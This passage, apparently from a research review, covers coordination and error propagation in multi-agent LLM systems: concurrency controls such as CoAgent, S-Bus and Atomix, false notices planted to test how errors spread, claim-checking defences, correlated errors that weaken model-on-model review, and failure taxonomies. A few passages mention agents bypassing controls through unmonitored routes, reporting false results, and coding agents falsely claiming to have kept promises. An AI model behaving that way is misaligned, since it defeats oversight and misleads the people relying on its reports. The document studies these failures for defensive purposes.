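CoAgent's errors all came from agents misjudging how a notice affected their own task, which happened in 5 of the 100 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. The agents used DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer such errors but did not test this.

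### What CoAgent assumes

Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's results are serializable under three assumptions. First, each agent would succeed alone from a suitable starting point. Second, agents act only through registered tools whose declarations are complete, and they read each notice before their next action. Third, an agent that receives a notice recognises whether the change matters and repairs exactly the work that depended on it.

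Tool declarations could easily be incomplete. A single command on a server cluster can set off changes that the command doesn't name. An engineer who logs in and changes a setting by hand bypasses the software, so no agent receives a notice. Declaring every tool by hand would also be slow. Lyu and colleagues therefore added a second kind of agent that can read the system but not change it, and builds tools when the working agents ask for them. A mistake in one of its declarations would undermine the proof.

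In a test that did not involve agents colliding, an agent that used such tools solved 63 of 71 server tasks, while an agent with an unrestricted command line solved 45 and took longer. Judging from the logs, the tools seem to have helped by pointing the agent towards kinds of fault that had appeared in earlier tasks.

The assumption about repair failed in 5% of runs, and the risk grows with the size of the job. If a project contains ten such encounters, each with an independent 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 40%.

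The proof also covers only the state after all agents have finished and dealt with their notices. Until then, outsiders can see results that the software will later correct. In the lamp example, a customer might pay €60 before the price becomes €48, and would receive no notice.

### Checking what an agent has read

An optimistic check needs a list of what each agent has read, and agents don't normally keep one. The software in *S-Bus* builds the list from ordinary web traffic. Agents fetch shared entries from a server, which records the version each agent received. The server rejects an agent's save if any version that agent received is out of date.

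The paper illustrates this with four agents fixing a fault in a program. Each writes its own entry, and all consult a shared description of the database. Two agents read that the program uses one kind of database, and a third then changes the description to another kind. The server's check rejects the first two agents' saves. Without the check, they would have saved work for the wrong database, even though nobody had overwritten their work.

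In a test where agents planned data pipelines, 590 of 639 saves were based on an outdated view when the check was off, compared with none of 638 when it was on. In a much larger stress test, the server rejected more than 427,000 conflicting saves, and no updates were lost. Two standard databases, PostgreSQL and Redis, did equally well with the same kind of check. The advantage of *S-Bus* is therefore that developers don't have to change the agents or record what the agents read.

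However, the record of reads is incomplete, because agents often rely on something they fetched several steps ago or learned in some other way. Only 26.1% of the entries that agents used in a step were recorded as fetched in that step. Keeping the record for a whole session raised the figure to 99.8% of the entries that agents said they had used. But agents overstated their use, by 49% according to a human reviewer, and the paper estimates that the record covers less than 70% of genuine reads.

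Using version checks to prevent stale reads and lost updates did not necessarily improve the agents' work. In 600 runs where each agent wrote its own entry, the results were equally coherent whether the agents had current or outdated information. In another 180 runs, where all the agents wrote into one shared text, the text contradicted itself in every run with the check and in 85.6% of runs without it. The check preserved every agent's contribution, including those that disagreed, whereas the usual rule that the last save wins deleted most of them. An AI model judged the coherence, and no human verified these ratings. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a shared text needs an editor or a fixed sequence of authors more than it needs a version check.

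### Holding effects until earlier work has finished

Atomix, software built by Mohammadi and colleagues, separates carrying out an action from making it final. In their example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix allows the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, but it holds the email and notifies the agent that the message is queued.

When the agent has finished, Atomix closes the list of everything this group of actions has read or changed. It then waits until no earlier work on those items can still arrive. To track this, it keeps a marker for each item, called a frontier, which moves forward as earlier jobs finish. Once every relevant frontier has moved far enough, Atomix makes the reservations final and sends the email. If the flight booking fails before then, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

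Suppose jobs 7 and 8 concern the same booking and job 8 finishes first. Atomix holds job 8's email until job 7 finishes. If job 7 then changes a date that job 8 has read, Atomix cancels job 8 and starts it again. Job 9 concerns a different booking, so it doesn't have to wait for either.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested 500 runs in which an email should not have gone out, for example because a later step failed or the agent chose a different plan. The results show how little compensation can do for an irreversible action:

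| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No control | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 |
| Returning to saved progress and repeating the steps | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool wrongly labelled | 300 |

Every method also delivered the 500 intended emails. Like Atomix, two older designs sent no unwanted emails, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row of the table matters most in practice because it shows that the protection disappears when a developer mislabels a tool.

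Atomix can't fully protect a job with two irreversible actions, such as a payment and an email. It releases them one after the other, and if the second fails permanently, nobody can undo the first. Atomix then records which action went through and reports it to a person. Software outside the payment and email services can't solve this, because both services would have to support a joint commit.

In one test, four copies of GPT-4o-mini that shared data cancelled retail orders or changed delivery addresses at the same time. Without controls, four agents made an average of three conflicting changes per run, and eight made seven. Locks that lasted for a single tool call didn't prevent any conflicts, because an agent released the lock between reading an order and changing it. Locks that lasted for the whole job prevented every conflict, as did Atomix and an optimistic check, but the long locks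 made agents wait even when they were working on different orders.

Mohammadi and colleagues ran a test that combined shared orders, irreversible confirmations and deliberate tool failures. At the lower failure rate, Atomix completed 84% of runs cleanly, the optimistic check 82% and the long locks 81%, and these differences are not significant. Agents without controls completed 67%. At the higher failure rate, Atomix completed 65%, the other two controls 62% each, and agents without controls 17%. These results are much stronger evidence for having some control that covers the whole job than for choosing Atomix over the other two.

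### Guards that block too much or too little

The version checks and condition checks that Zheng and colleagues compared can each block a safe action or let through an unsafe one.

With no check, 45.5% of all writes in their database test were unsafe. Checking the record first and writing in a separate step gave exactly the same figure, because the researchers timed each change to arrive between the two steps. They then tested three guards that check and write in a single step:

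| What the guard tests | Harmless changes that made it block a safe action | Unforeseen hazards it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 2 of 5 |
| Has the record's version changed? | 80% | 2 of 5 |
| Do the action's written conditions still hold? | 0% | 5 of 5 |

All three guards stopped every unsafe action that the written conditions covered. The two broader guards also caught three of the five unforeseen hazards, such as an expired approval, because those happened to change the record itself. They missed the other two hazards, which involved information stored elsewhere. In one, an agent deleted a file just after another agent had begun to rely on it, and the file's record showed no change.

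Adding the missing condition did not fully solve this problem. Zheng and colleagues extended the delete command to check first for anything that relied on the file. The check worked if the other agent had already saved its reference, but missed the reference in all 100 trials when the agent was still saving it. The researchers eliminated the error by making both agents lock the file's record first, which added about 0.2 milliseconds. So even a well-written condition can need a lock when it depends on several records.

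A lock held only during the write can also have less overhead than the locks in the tests by Lyu and colleagues, which agents held while they reasoned. In the guard study, agents took the lock only after they had finished thinking. The rate of safe completion was 89.8% with this lock, 74.4% with the check on conditions and 38.1% with the version check. The lock had the highest rate partly because it made the competing change wait until the agent had finished.

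### Enforced order or repair by the agents

These experiments are relevant to a disagreement about whether agents or software should resolve conflicts. Yang and colleagues want software to enforce order without relying on the agents. They argue that agents need to be much better at managing locks and reasoning about conflicts themselves, and that instructions in a prompt are easy to add but the protection they give fails easily. They cite CodeR, a coding system that solved 22% of its problems when it scheduled dependent tasks in order and 10% when researchers removed the schedule.

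Lyu and colleagues reply, in effect, that software can detect a change but usually can't determine whether it matters. If agent B has listed a whole cluster and someone then adds a line to a log file, a strict check discards B's work unnecessarily, while a language model can identify the line as irrelevant.

CoAgent's results support this reply, but the coding experiments give reasons for caution. In the failures that Khatua and colleagues examined, the most common cause was an agent ignoring what its partner had already told it. However, those agents received loosely worded messages about code they couldn't see, whereas CoAgent's notices identify what changed and include its new value, and the agent can reread the changed item.

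Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that the content of a notice makes a large difference. They blocked an action that had become unsafe, told the agent why in one of four ways, and recorded how often it tried the same action again:

| What the agent learned | Unsafe repeat attempts |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
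| A condition has failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, with its current value | 1.6% |

The agents were small open models, and the worst of them repeated the action 96.5% of the time when given the vaguest notice and 4.6% of the time when given the most precise one. Larger models may need less help. But a rate of 1.6% still leaves some repeated actions, and Zheng and colleagues kept the block in place whatever the agent decided.

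Du and colleagues compared advice with enforcement more directly. In their Relic system, a team of coding agents turns recurring problems into rules, such as requiring review of any change to code that others depend on. They gave new teams the rules from earlier projects. Teams without the rules passed 25.4% of the behavioural tests, teams that could read them passed 34.6%, and teams whose software also enforced them passed 41.2%. Reading the rules accounted for more than half of the total gain.

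CoAgent also enforces a good deal, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Its software sets the order, undoes misplaced changes and holds back irreversible actions without asking the agents. Each agent decides only whether a change affects its work and how to repair it. Lyu and colleagues explain why notices alone would not be enough with an example of two agents that halve each other's numbers forever.

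The guard study offers an alternative in which software makes that decision by testing conditions written in advance. This avoids an agent's lapses of judgment but misses any hazard that nobody thought of, which an agent might notice. Neither study compared the two approaches on the same tasks, so it is unclear which makes fewer mistakes.

The better approach also depends on how much harm an error does. On the server cluster, CoAgent saved 17.4 seconds per run compared with working in turn. If one run in twenty goes wrong there, as it did across the ten workloads, agents save just under six minutes for each error. A faulty program that goes unnoticed until live users run into it could easily do more harm than a six-minute delay, so the agents should probably take turns. When agents work for hours on drafts that someone will review anyway, the saving is much larger and errors do less harm,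 so repair by the agents is more attractive.

### Small tests with willing agents

Most of these experiments are small compared with the systems that companies might build. CoAgent's comparison used two agents at a time, and the largest test of Atomix with a real language model used eight. The runs on the server cluster lasted about a minute. The experiments don't show how well agents would cope over hours of work, when they would accumulate more outdated information and receive more notices.

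The researchers also arranged the collisions, which can greatly change the results. In the guard study, checking a record and then writing in a separate step was unsafe 45.5% of the time when the researchers timed each change to arrive between the check and the write. When changes arrived at random, the same method was unsafe at most 0.2% of the time, because the gap lasted only a fraction of a millisecond. The method is flawed, but the flaw may rarely matter if the final check and the write are close together.

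All of the control systems depend on information about what the agents do. In further tests by Mohammadi and colleagues, incomplete declarations of what a tool touched led to 66 conflicts in 200 trials. Researchers who build and label a handful of tools for an experiment probably make fewer such omissions than a company with hundreds of tools from different suppliers.

The agents in these experiments had no reason to deceive one another or get around the controls. An agent that found an unmonitored route to the database, or reported a false result to finish sooner, could defeat CoAgent, *S-Bus* or Atomix without breaking any of their internal rules. False reports can occur even among agents with a shared goal, as when the coding agents claimed to have kept promises they had not kept.

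Finally, the researchers mostly compared their systems with their own implementations of the older methods. The optimistic check in the study by Lyu and colleagues restarted an agent whenever anything it had read changed. A check on conditions, like the one in the guard study, would have caused fewer restarts and might have narrowed CoAgent's lead.

Scores also depend on which tasks are counted. Du and colleagues excluded 183 of CooperBench's 652 pairs as broken and report that Relic passed 79.1% of the rest, the best published result for a team of equal agents. That score is not comparable with the 51% and 61% that GPT-5.5 achieved on the full set. On the 47 pairs where Du and colleagues compared Relic with a single agent running the same model, Relic passed 28 and the single agent passed 26, a difference that could be due to chance.

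## Experiments on errors passing between agents

The branching model depends on how often agents accept an error that reaches them. Researchers can measure this by planting a known falsehood in a team of agents and recording which agents repeat it or build on it.

### One false notice in six teams

Xie and colleagues assembled teams of three or four agents with six popular toolkits for connecting agents. They planted an outdated but believable notice about a data source's move in the standing instructions of the agent that acted first. After each message, they measured the share of agents that had adopted the notice. An agent counted if its output repeated or relied on the notice, but not if it mentioned the notice only to reject it.

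| Arrangement | Toolkit | Agents that adopted the notice | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | MetaGPT | 100% | One agent at a time |
| Chain | LangChain | 89.2% | One agent at a time |
| Manager and workers | LangGraph, CrewAI | 100% in both | To all the workers once the manager had adopted it |
| Shared discussion | AutoGen, CAMEL | 100% in both | To everyone within three messages |

The notice spread even in the teams that included a reviewer or quality tester. The reviewer in the LangChain team, for example, saw only the earlier agents' output, so it probably had no way to tell that the notice was out of date.

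The result also depends heavily on where the researchers put the notice. It was in the first agent's standing instructions, which developers train models to follow, so the agent was almost certain to accept it. In other tests, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message. A plainly worded claim rarely reached the team's final result, except in MetaGPT's work on maths problems, where it reached the result in 46.7% of runs. When the researchers made the claim look like a legitimate part of the job, it reached the final result in at least three-quarters of runs with five of the six toolkits. How a claim is introduced therefore seems to matter at least as much as how the team is arranged.

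Agents seldom dropped a claim once they had accepted it. The researchers fitted their repeated-exposure model to these runs and estimated that an agent's chance of recovering was at most 2% per step. However, the runs were short and left little time for correction.

### Where the error enters

In the two teams with a manager, the planted notice reached every agent if it started with the manager. If it started with a worker, it reached only 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. Workers in these teams communicate mainly through the manager, so a worker's mistake spreads only if the manager passes it on.

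The first step in a process can have similar influence. Reid and colleagues describe Barrak's experiment with three agents, a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier mistakes.

Yu and colleagues compared errors given to every agent in a team with errors given to only one. The teams answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The experiments used three Qwen models and six team arrangements, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy. When the error was in material that the whole team received, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When it was in one agent's input, accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 points.

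Even the most accurate model lost 21 to 33 points when the whole team received the error. The drop also depended on how the agents were arranged. It was smallest in a feedback loop, where a team using one of the smaller models went from 34% to 28%. The same model went from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages freely.

These small losses from isolated errors are consistent with the near-total spread of the planted notice. In the question-answering teams, the other agents still had the correct text and could outvote or correct the misled agent. Yu and colleagues also counted wrong final answers, whereas Xie and colleagues counted every agent that adopted the claim. For a company with limited time for checking, the results support reviewing the shared source material and the first plan before reviewing each worker's output.

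### Errors that shrink along a chain

Passing work along a chain can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that the models made themselves. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new version. The researchers split each answer into single claims and scored each claim from 0 (fully supported by the facts) to 1 (unsupported).

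In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Tracing claims from one agent to the next shows what happened to them:

| What the next agent did | Share of traced claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 35.2% |
| Left a false claim unchanged | 21.3% |
| Made a false claim weaker | 19.4% |
| Deleted a claim | 11.4% |
| Made a false claim worse | 7.3% |
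| Spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| Changed the meaning in some other way | 1.6% |

Part of the improvement came from the agents saying less. Factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9% along the three-agent chains, while a single agent scored 79.2%. A single model that could consult retrieved documents scored 81.5%, but its answers contained more unsupported claims than the chains' final answers.

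Each model's average score also matches the average for one position in the chain, which implies that in the main runs GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. The last position may therefore have scored well partly because Llama makes fewer unsupported claims. When Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order, chains that ended with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, and those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 (lower is better). GPT-5.3 still did better in last place than in first, where it scored roughly 0.42, so having earlier drafts to work from probably helped too.

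The type of error may explain why these mistakes shrank while the planted notice spread. A model trained on a great deal of text about photosynthesis can recognise a false statement about it, but it can't use its training to check whether a particular company has moved its data. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe tests with planted errors and with chains of five and seven agents, which would allow a more direct comparison, but report no results for them.

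### Predicting the damage from each agent's responses

Testing every possible error in every possible team would be slow. REPA, the method that Yu and colleagues use to predict the effect from each agent's responses, has four steps:

1. **Run the team twice** on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error.
2. **Compare the two runs.** Another model, the observer, compares each agent's inputs and outputs across the runs. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 on four scales: factual errors, invented content, departures from the source, and irrelevance.
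3. **Estimate each agent's response.** One set of multipliers describes how changes in the source and in other agents' messages alter the agent's input. Another describes how a change in its input alters its output.
4. **Combine the responses.** Multiply along every path from the planted error to the final answer, then add the paths together.

An agent's input changes by *x*ᵢₙ = *Af* and its output by *x*ₒᵤₜ = *Mxᵢₙ*, where *f* lists the changes in everything the agent receives, and *A* and *M* contain the two sets of multipliers.

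Suppose a team has a planner, a writer and an editor, and we track only factual errors. A false date changes the planner's input by 0.5. If the planner passes on 80% of that change, the plan changes by 0.4. If the writer passes on half of the change in the plan, the draft changes by 0.2. The editor reads both the draft and the plan, and the final text picks up half of the change in the draft and a quarter of the change in the plan. The predicted change in the final text is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2.

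After this preparation, the method can predict the result for a new question from the planted change and the team's structure, without measuring the later agents. The rank correlation of 0.84 reported earlier is an average over the three models, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.85. The comparison method, which estimated the effect on the final answer in a single step, ranged from 0.36 to 0.58.

A rank correlation measures only whether the predictions put the test conditions in the right order. REPA was only slightly better than the single-step method at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. It is therefore more useful for identifying the most vulnerable set-up than for estimating how much damage an error would do.

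The same pattern appears in ErrPropBench-10, a set of 1,500 questions that Yu and colleagues built to test the method on ten subjects and question collections. Rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Photosynthesis had a correlation of 0.82 but an average error of 0.39, while DNA had a correlation of 0.93 and an average error of only 0.02.

The observer was supposed to disregard the information about the planted error in its instructions, but that information may have influenced its scores. The tests covered only one family of models, in fixed arrangements and without tools, so a company would have to repeat the measurements for its own agents. About 100 measurements per agent gave reasonably stable estimates.

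### Finding and repairing the faulty agent

If the final answer is wrong, comparing two runs may show changes in many agents, most of which only reacted to another agent's mistake. Yu and colleagues used a related calculation to find the original fault. They took each agent's deterioration, subtracted the part that earlier agents could explain, and chose the agent with the most left over.

To test a method for identifying faulty agents, researchers instructed one agent to return a placeholder instead of doing its work. The method identified the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method based only on changes in each agent. It also reduced false alarms from 23% to 5%.

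In a repair test, disabling one or two agents lowered the team's accuracy from 32% to about 17%. Restoring the original instructions of the one agent the method selected, then rerunning the task, raised accuracy to about 31%.

This was easier than finding a plausible falsehood, because an agent that returns a placeholder has obviously stopped working and the researchers had a healthy run of the same question for comparison. In practice, an operator facing a wrong answer has no such run and would need to rely on earlier tests or check the facts.

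### How team structure changes the damage

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team across nine models and six collections of tasks. They gave every arrangement the same tools and total computing budget. They estimated from the logs how much extra work failures between agents caused, rather than planting errors. They call this measure error amplification and set it at 1 for a single agent.

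The last three columns show how the teams' scores compared with those of a single agent:

| Team structure | Error amplification | Financial analysis | Software repair | Planning in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents, with their answers joined together | 17.2 | +57% | −15% | −70% |
| Equal agents that debate | 7.8 | +75% | −5% | −42% |
| Coordinator, with some direct contact between workers | 5.1 | +73% | −2% | −39% |
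| Coordinator that combines and checks the workers' results | 4.4 | +81% | −3% | −50% |

Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and a single agent on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2, so the amplification figure of 17.2 does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also found that amplification had no significant relationship with success once they accounted for other features of the team, such as its efficiency. The independent teams were at a particular disadvantage because the software joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote.

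The team with a coordinator amplified errors the least, but its performance depended on the task. In financial analysis, one worker could study regulation, another company filings and a third the effect on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a video game, the task was to make an object from available materials. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the object. The team assigned separate agents to the recipe, the inventory and the crafting, and used much of its budget on messages.

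Using a team had an average effect close to zero across all six collections. Adding agents tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. A formula based on the results identified the best structure for 87% of configurations held back for testing, but explained only about 37% of the variation in scores.

These results and the planted notice suggest that a coordinator can stop a worker's error before others see it, but that nobody is in the same position to stop the coordinator's own errors. A company that relies on central review therefore needs a separate check on the coordinator.

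### Why a second model is a weak check

Using one model to check another works poorly when both make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

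The 60% covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it is not the share of all the first model's errors that a second model would miss. Suppose the second model also fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it confirms 30% of the first model's errors. If it chose at random among three wrong answers, it would confirm about 17%. In this example, the second model still catches many errors, but it misses nearly twice as many as it would if it chose its wrong answers at random.

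Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, gave the same wrong answers more often. But choosing models from different companies did not guarantee different mistakes. One model from Google and one from Writer, an AI company, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

The overlap also affects models that grade other models' work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a model acting as judge treated its own answers as the correct ones. It overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted the mistakes they shared. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A weaker model used as a reviewer to save money may therefore reject good work as well as accept bad work.

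Some of the apparent overlap in models' errors comes from faulty test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models and found seven questions on which at least 36 of them chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions were rare, however, and do not explain most of the agreement.

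Shared blind spots become more dangerous when agents discuss their answers. Agents can agree on a wrong conclusion and reinforce it, which Reid and colleagues call false consensus. This can happen because the agents independently make the same mistake or because they defer to the apparent majority. Mixing models addresses shared mistakes more directly than it addresses deference. Belief in a mailing list that did not exist spread through the AI Village team even though the team used models from several companies.

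To reduce the pressure to agree, Reid and colleagues suggest having agents answer before seeing the others' answers and varying the order in which they contribute. They also suggest assigning one agent to disagree and shortening the discussion history. They give no figures for how well these measures work.

### Blocking false claims before they spread

Xie and colleagues built and tested a defence that intercepts messages between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the software returns the message to the agent that wrote it, with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, it removes the claim and sends the rest of the message on.

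Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. The fastest mode labels these as unverified and lets them through. The balanced mode checks them against outside evidence if they come from an influential agent, such as a manager or summariser. The strict mode checks all of them.

The researchers tested these modes and three alternatives on teams built with three of the toolkits, again planting one false claim per run. A run counted as clean if the false claim did not affect the final result.

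| Defence | Clean runs | Clean runs with a usable result | Tokens per usable result | Time per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| Claim checks, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Claim checks, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Claim checks, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |
| Filter on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 s |
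| Guard on which agent may pass work to which | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 s |

Self-review did badly, probably because an agent that had accepted the claim had no new evidence against it. The whole-message filter kept the claim out of most results but usually stopped the team from finishing its work, because it replaced the entire message if it judged any part unsafe. The balanced mode was almost as effective as the strict mode at about half the cost. This fits the finding that errors from a manager spread much further than errors from a worker.

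When the researchers kept the detection of false claims but removed the blocking and rewriting, only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% without any defence. This version also used almost five times as many tokens as no defence. Without splitting messages into single claims, 40% of runs stayed clean.

The success rates depend on having reliable evidence to check against. Xie and colleagues built the reference collection themselves, and many companies have no up-to-date record of which internal notices still apply. The defence was also less effective in LangGraph, where even the strict mode kept only 76.7% of runs clean when the planted message was presented as an urgent security matter.

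### Other ways to contain an error

Better evidence can help even when nobody has planted an error. Yu and colleagues used their method to select one agent, then gave it retrieved documents. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, and token use rose by 16%. Giving every agent the same documents used far more tokens, and accuracy was similar for two of the three models and higher for the third. The test supports supplying independent evidence to a well-placed agent, but it does not show how well that would stop a false claim already in circulation.

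The benefit of mixing models is harder to isolate. In the tests by Jamshidi and colleagues, a chain of different models ended with a score of 0.272 for unsupported claims, compared with 0.371 when one model revised its own answer. But the mixed chain ended with Llama, so the difference may come more from that model than from the mixture.

Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, such as the flight-booking form described earlier, as one of the most effective ways to prevent cascades. None of the planted-error experiments compared the same team with and without such forms. The closest test is the MetaGPT team, whose agents pass on fixed kinds of documents, such as requirements and designs. The outdated notice still reached every agent. These documents are looser than a form with required fields, so the comparison is only approximate.

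Reid and colleagues also propose saving checkpoints and returning all the agents to the last good one after an error, but they don't measure how well this works. The defence by Xie and colleagues includes a step they call rollback, but it returns a message to its author before other agents have received it. Restoring a team after several agents have used the message would require something closer to a database's cascading abort.

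Contaminated work builds up the longer an error goes uncorrected. When Xie and colleagues corrected an error at the second step, the agents had produced one round of contaminated work on average, compared with 3.9 rounds by the sixth step. These figures measure how much work may need redoing, not how strongly agents resist a correction.

### From wrong answers to harmful actions

Nearly all of these experiments measured what agents wrote, and none measured the harm from actions based on a planted error. The agents in the study by Kim and colleagues did edit software and run commands, but the researchers scored whether the agents completed the task. It is therefore uncertain whether an agent that repeats a false claim in a report would also make a payment or delete a file because of it. An agent might be more careful before taking such an action, or it might treat another agent's claim as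 sufficient authority for it.

The defences may also work differently when agents can act. The software built by Xie and colleagues checks messages between agents. An agent that has already accepted a false price and can change the shop's database directly may do so without sending a message for the software to block. Protecting the database would require a similar check on the tool that makes the change.

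Agents that take actions may also leave less time to correct mistakes. In the chains studied by Jamshidi and colleagues, the third agent could fix a mistake in the first agent's draft because nobody had acted on the draft yet.

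## Studies of agent logs, code repositories and working deployments

To learn how often agents fail in ordinary use, some researchers have read the logs of agent teams, searched public code projects for conflicting changes, reviewed bug reports and asked companies about the agents they run. Experiments that set up collisions between agents or plant falsehoods can't show how often these failures happen in ordinary use.

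### Fourteen kinds of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected more than 1,600 logs of agent teams working on benchmark problems. The teams ran on seven frameworks, which are toolkits for building and connecting agents. The researchers read 150 logs closely and used them to draw up MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure.

People who applied the list independently reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which is high agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then used a language model to label more logs. It matched the human experts 94% of the time, according to Meiklejohn's (2026) research review, *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*.

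| Group | Kind of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeats a step | 15.7% |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeys the task description | 11.8% |
| | Loses earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Disobeys its assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
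| | Doesn't ask when something is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | 0.9% |
| Checking (23.5%) | Checks the result incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checks the result partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stops too early | 6.2% |

The percentages are shares of all the failures found, so they add up to 100 and do not show how likely a run is to fail in a given way. An agent working alone could also repeat a step, fail to recognise when to stop or act against its own reasoning, and these three kinds of failure make up 41% of the total.

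Between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the framework. Those rates are weak evidence of how often the frameworks fail in ordinary use, because researchers pick benchmark problems hard enough to show differences between systems.

### Errors in runs that succeed

Studying only failed runs can make a common but harmless behaviour look like a cause of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared failed and successful debates between agents. A model labelled the debates without access to their outcomes, and found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates.

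| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Sticking to a wrong view of the problem | 8% | 60% |

Agents in failed debates made no more reasoning errors than agents in successful ones, but recovered from them less often. Giving agents retrieved documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two collections of questions. Enlarging the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. The debaters mostly exchanged messages, so these results are more relevant to error cascades than to conflicting writes.

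*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) made the same comparison using MAST's 14 labels, which it applied to agents that carried out investigations. With the model Gemini 3 Flash, 71% of failed runs contained a repeated step, but so did 59% of successful ones. Incorrect checking appeared in 66% of failed runs and only 14% of successful ones. At least for this model and task, repeating a step, the most frequent failure in MAST, is therefore a weak sign that a run failed, and incorrect checking, which is less frequent, is a much better one.

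The MAST logs came from models of the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, which developers have since replaced. The investigation study used newer models and still found the same kinds of failure. It can't show whether these failures have become rarer, because its tasks were different from those in the MAST logs.

Better models may be more vulnerable to some failures. Meiklejohn describes MAS-FIRE, a test in which researchers introduced faults into agent teams. When they told an agent to accept another's instructions unconditionally, GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness, while the generally weaker DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes the gap to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly, including bad ones.

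Automatic labelling adds some uncertainty to all of these figures. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several models the same final answers from agent teams, along with the correct answers, and the models gave different detailed causes for the failures. In the debate study, automatic labels matched human ones better for broad groups of failures than for narrow types (scores of 0.91 and 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match). The totals for MAST's three broad groups are therefore probably more reliable than the shares for its 14 narrower types.

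### Misunderstandings or stale reads

Yang and colleagues attribute the whole misalignment group to stale reads and inconsistent state. They report that the group accounts for 36.9% of failures, a figure from an earlier version of the study with about 200 logs. Lyu and colleagues write, more cautiously, that the group includes agents that act on the same thing without knowing about each other.

The breakdown of the group makes the stronger reading hard to accept. The largest part, 13.2% of all failures, is agents acting against their own reasoning, which an out-of-date value doesn't explain. An agent can also fail to ask about an unclear request without having an out-of-date value. Stale information could more easily explain why an agent ignores another's input, restarts a conversation or lacks something another agent knew, but these three kinds make up only about 5% of all failures. *Token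 Coherence* (2026) points to another candidate outside the group, the 2.8% of failures in which agents lose part of the conversation and return to an earlier version of their work. Including these brings the total to about 8%. This sorting is rough because it relies on the names of the failure types, and some cases of drifting from the task could also have started with a stale plan.

Khan argues that MAST documents a different class of failure, and that concurrency failures are largely missing from such lists because current benchmarks seldom make agents compete for the same data. Khan's search of 600 MAST logs found no stale reads of the kind it looked for, which is consistent with that explanation.

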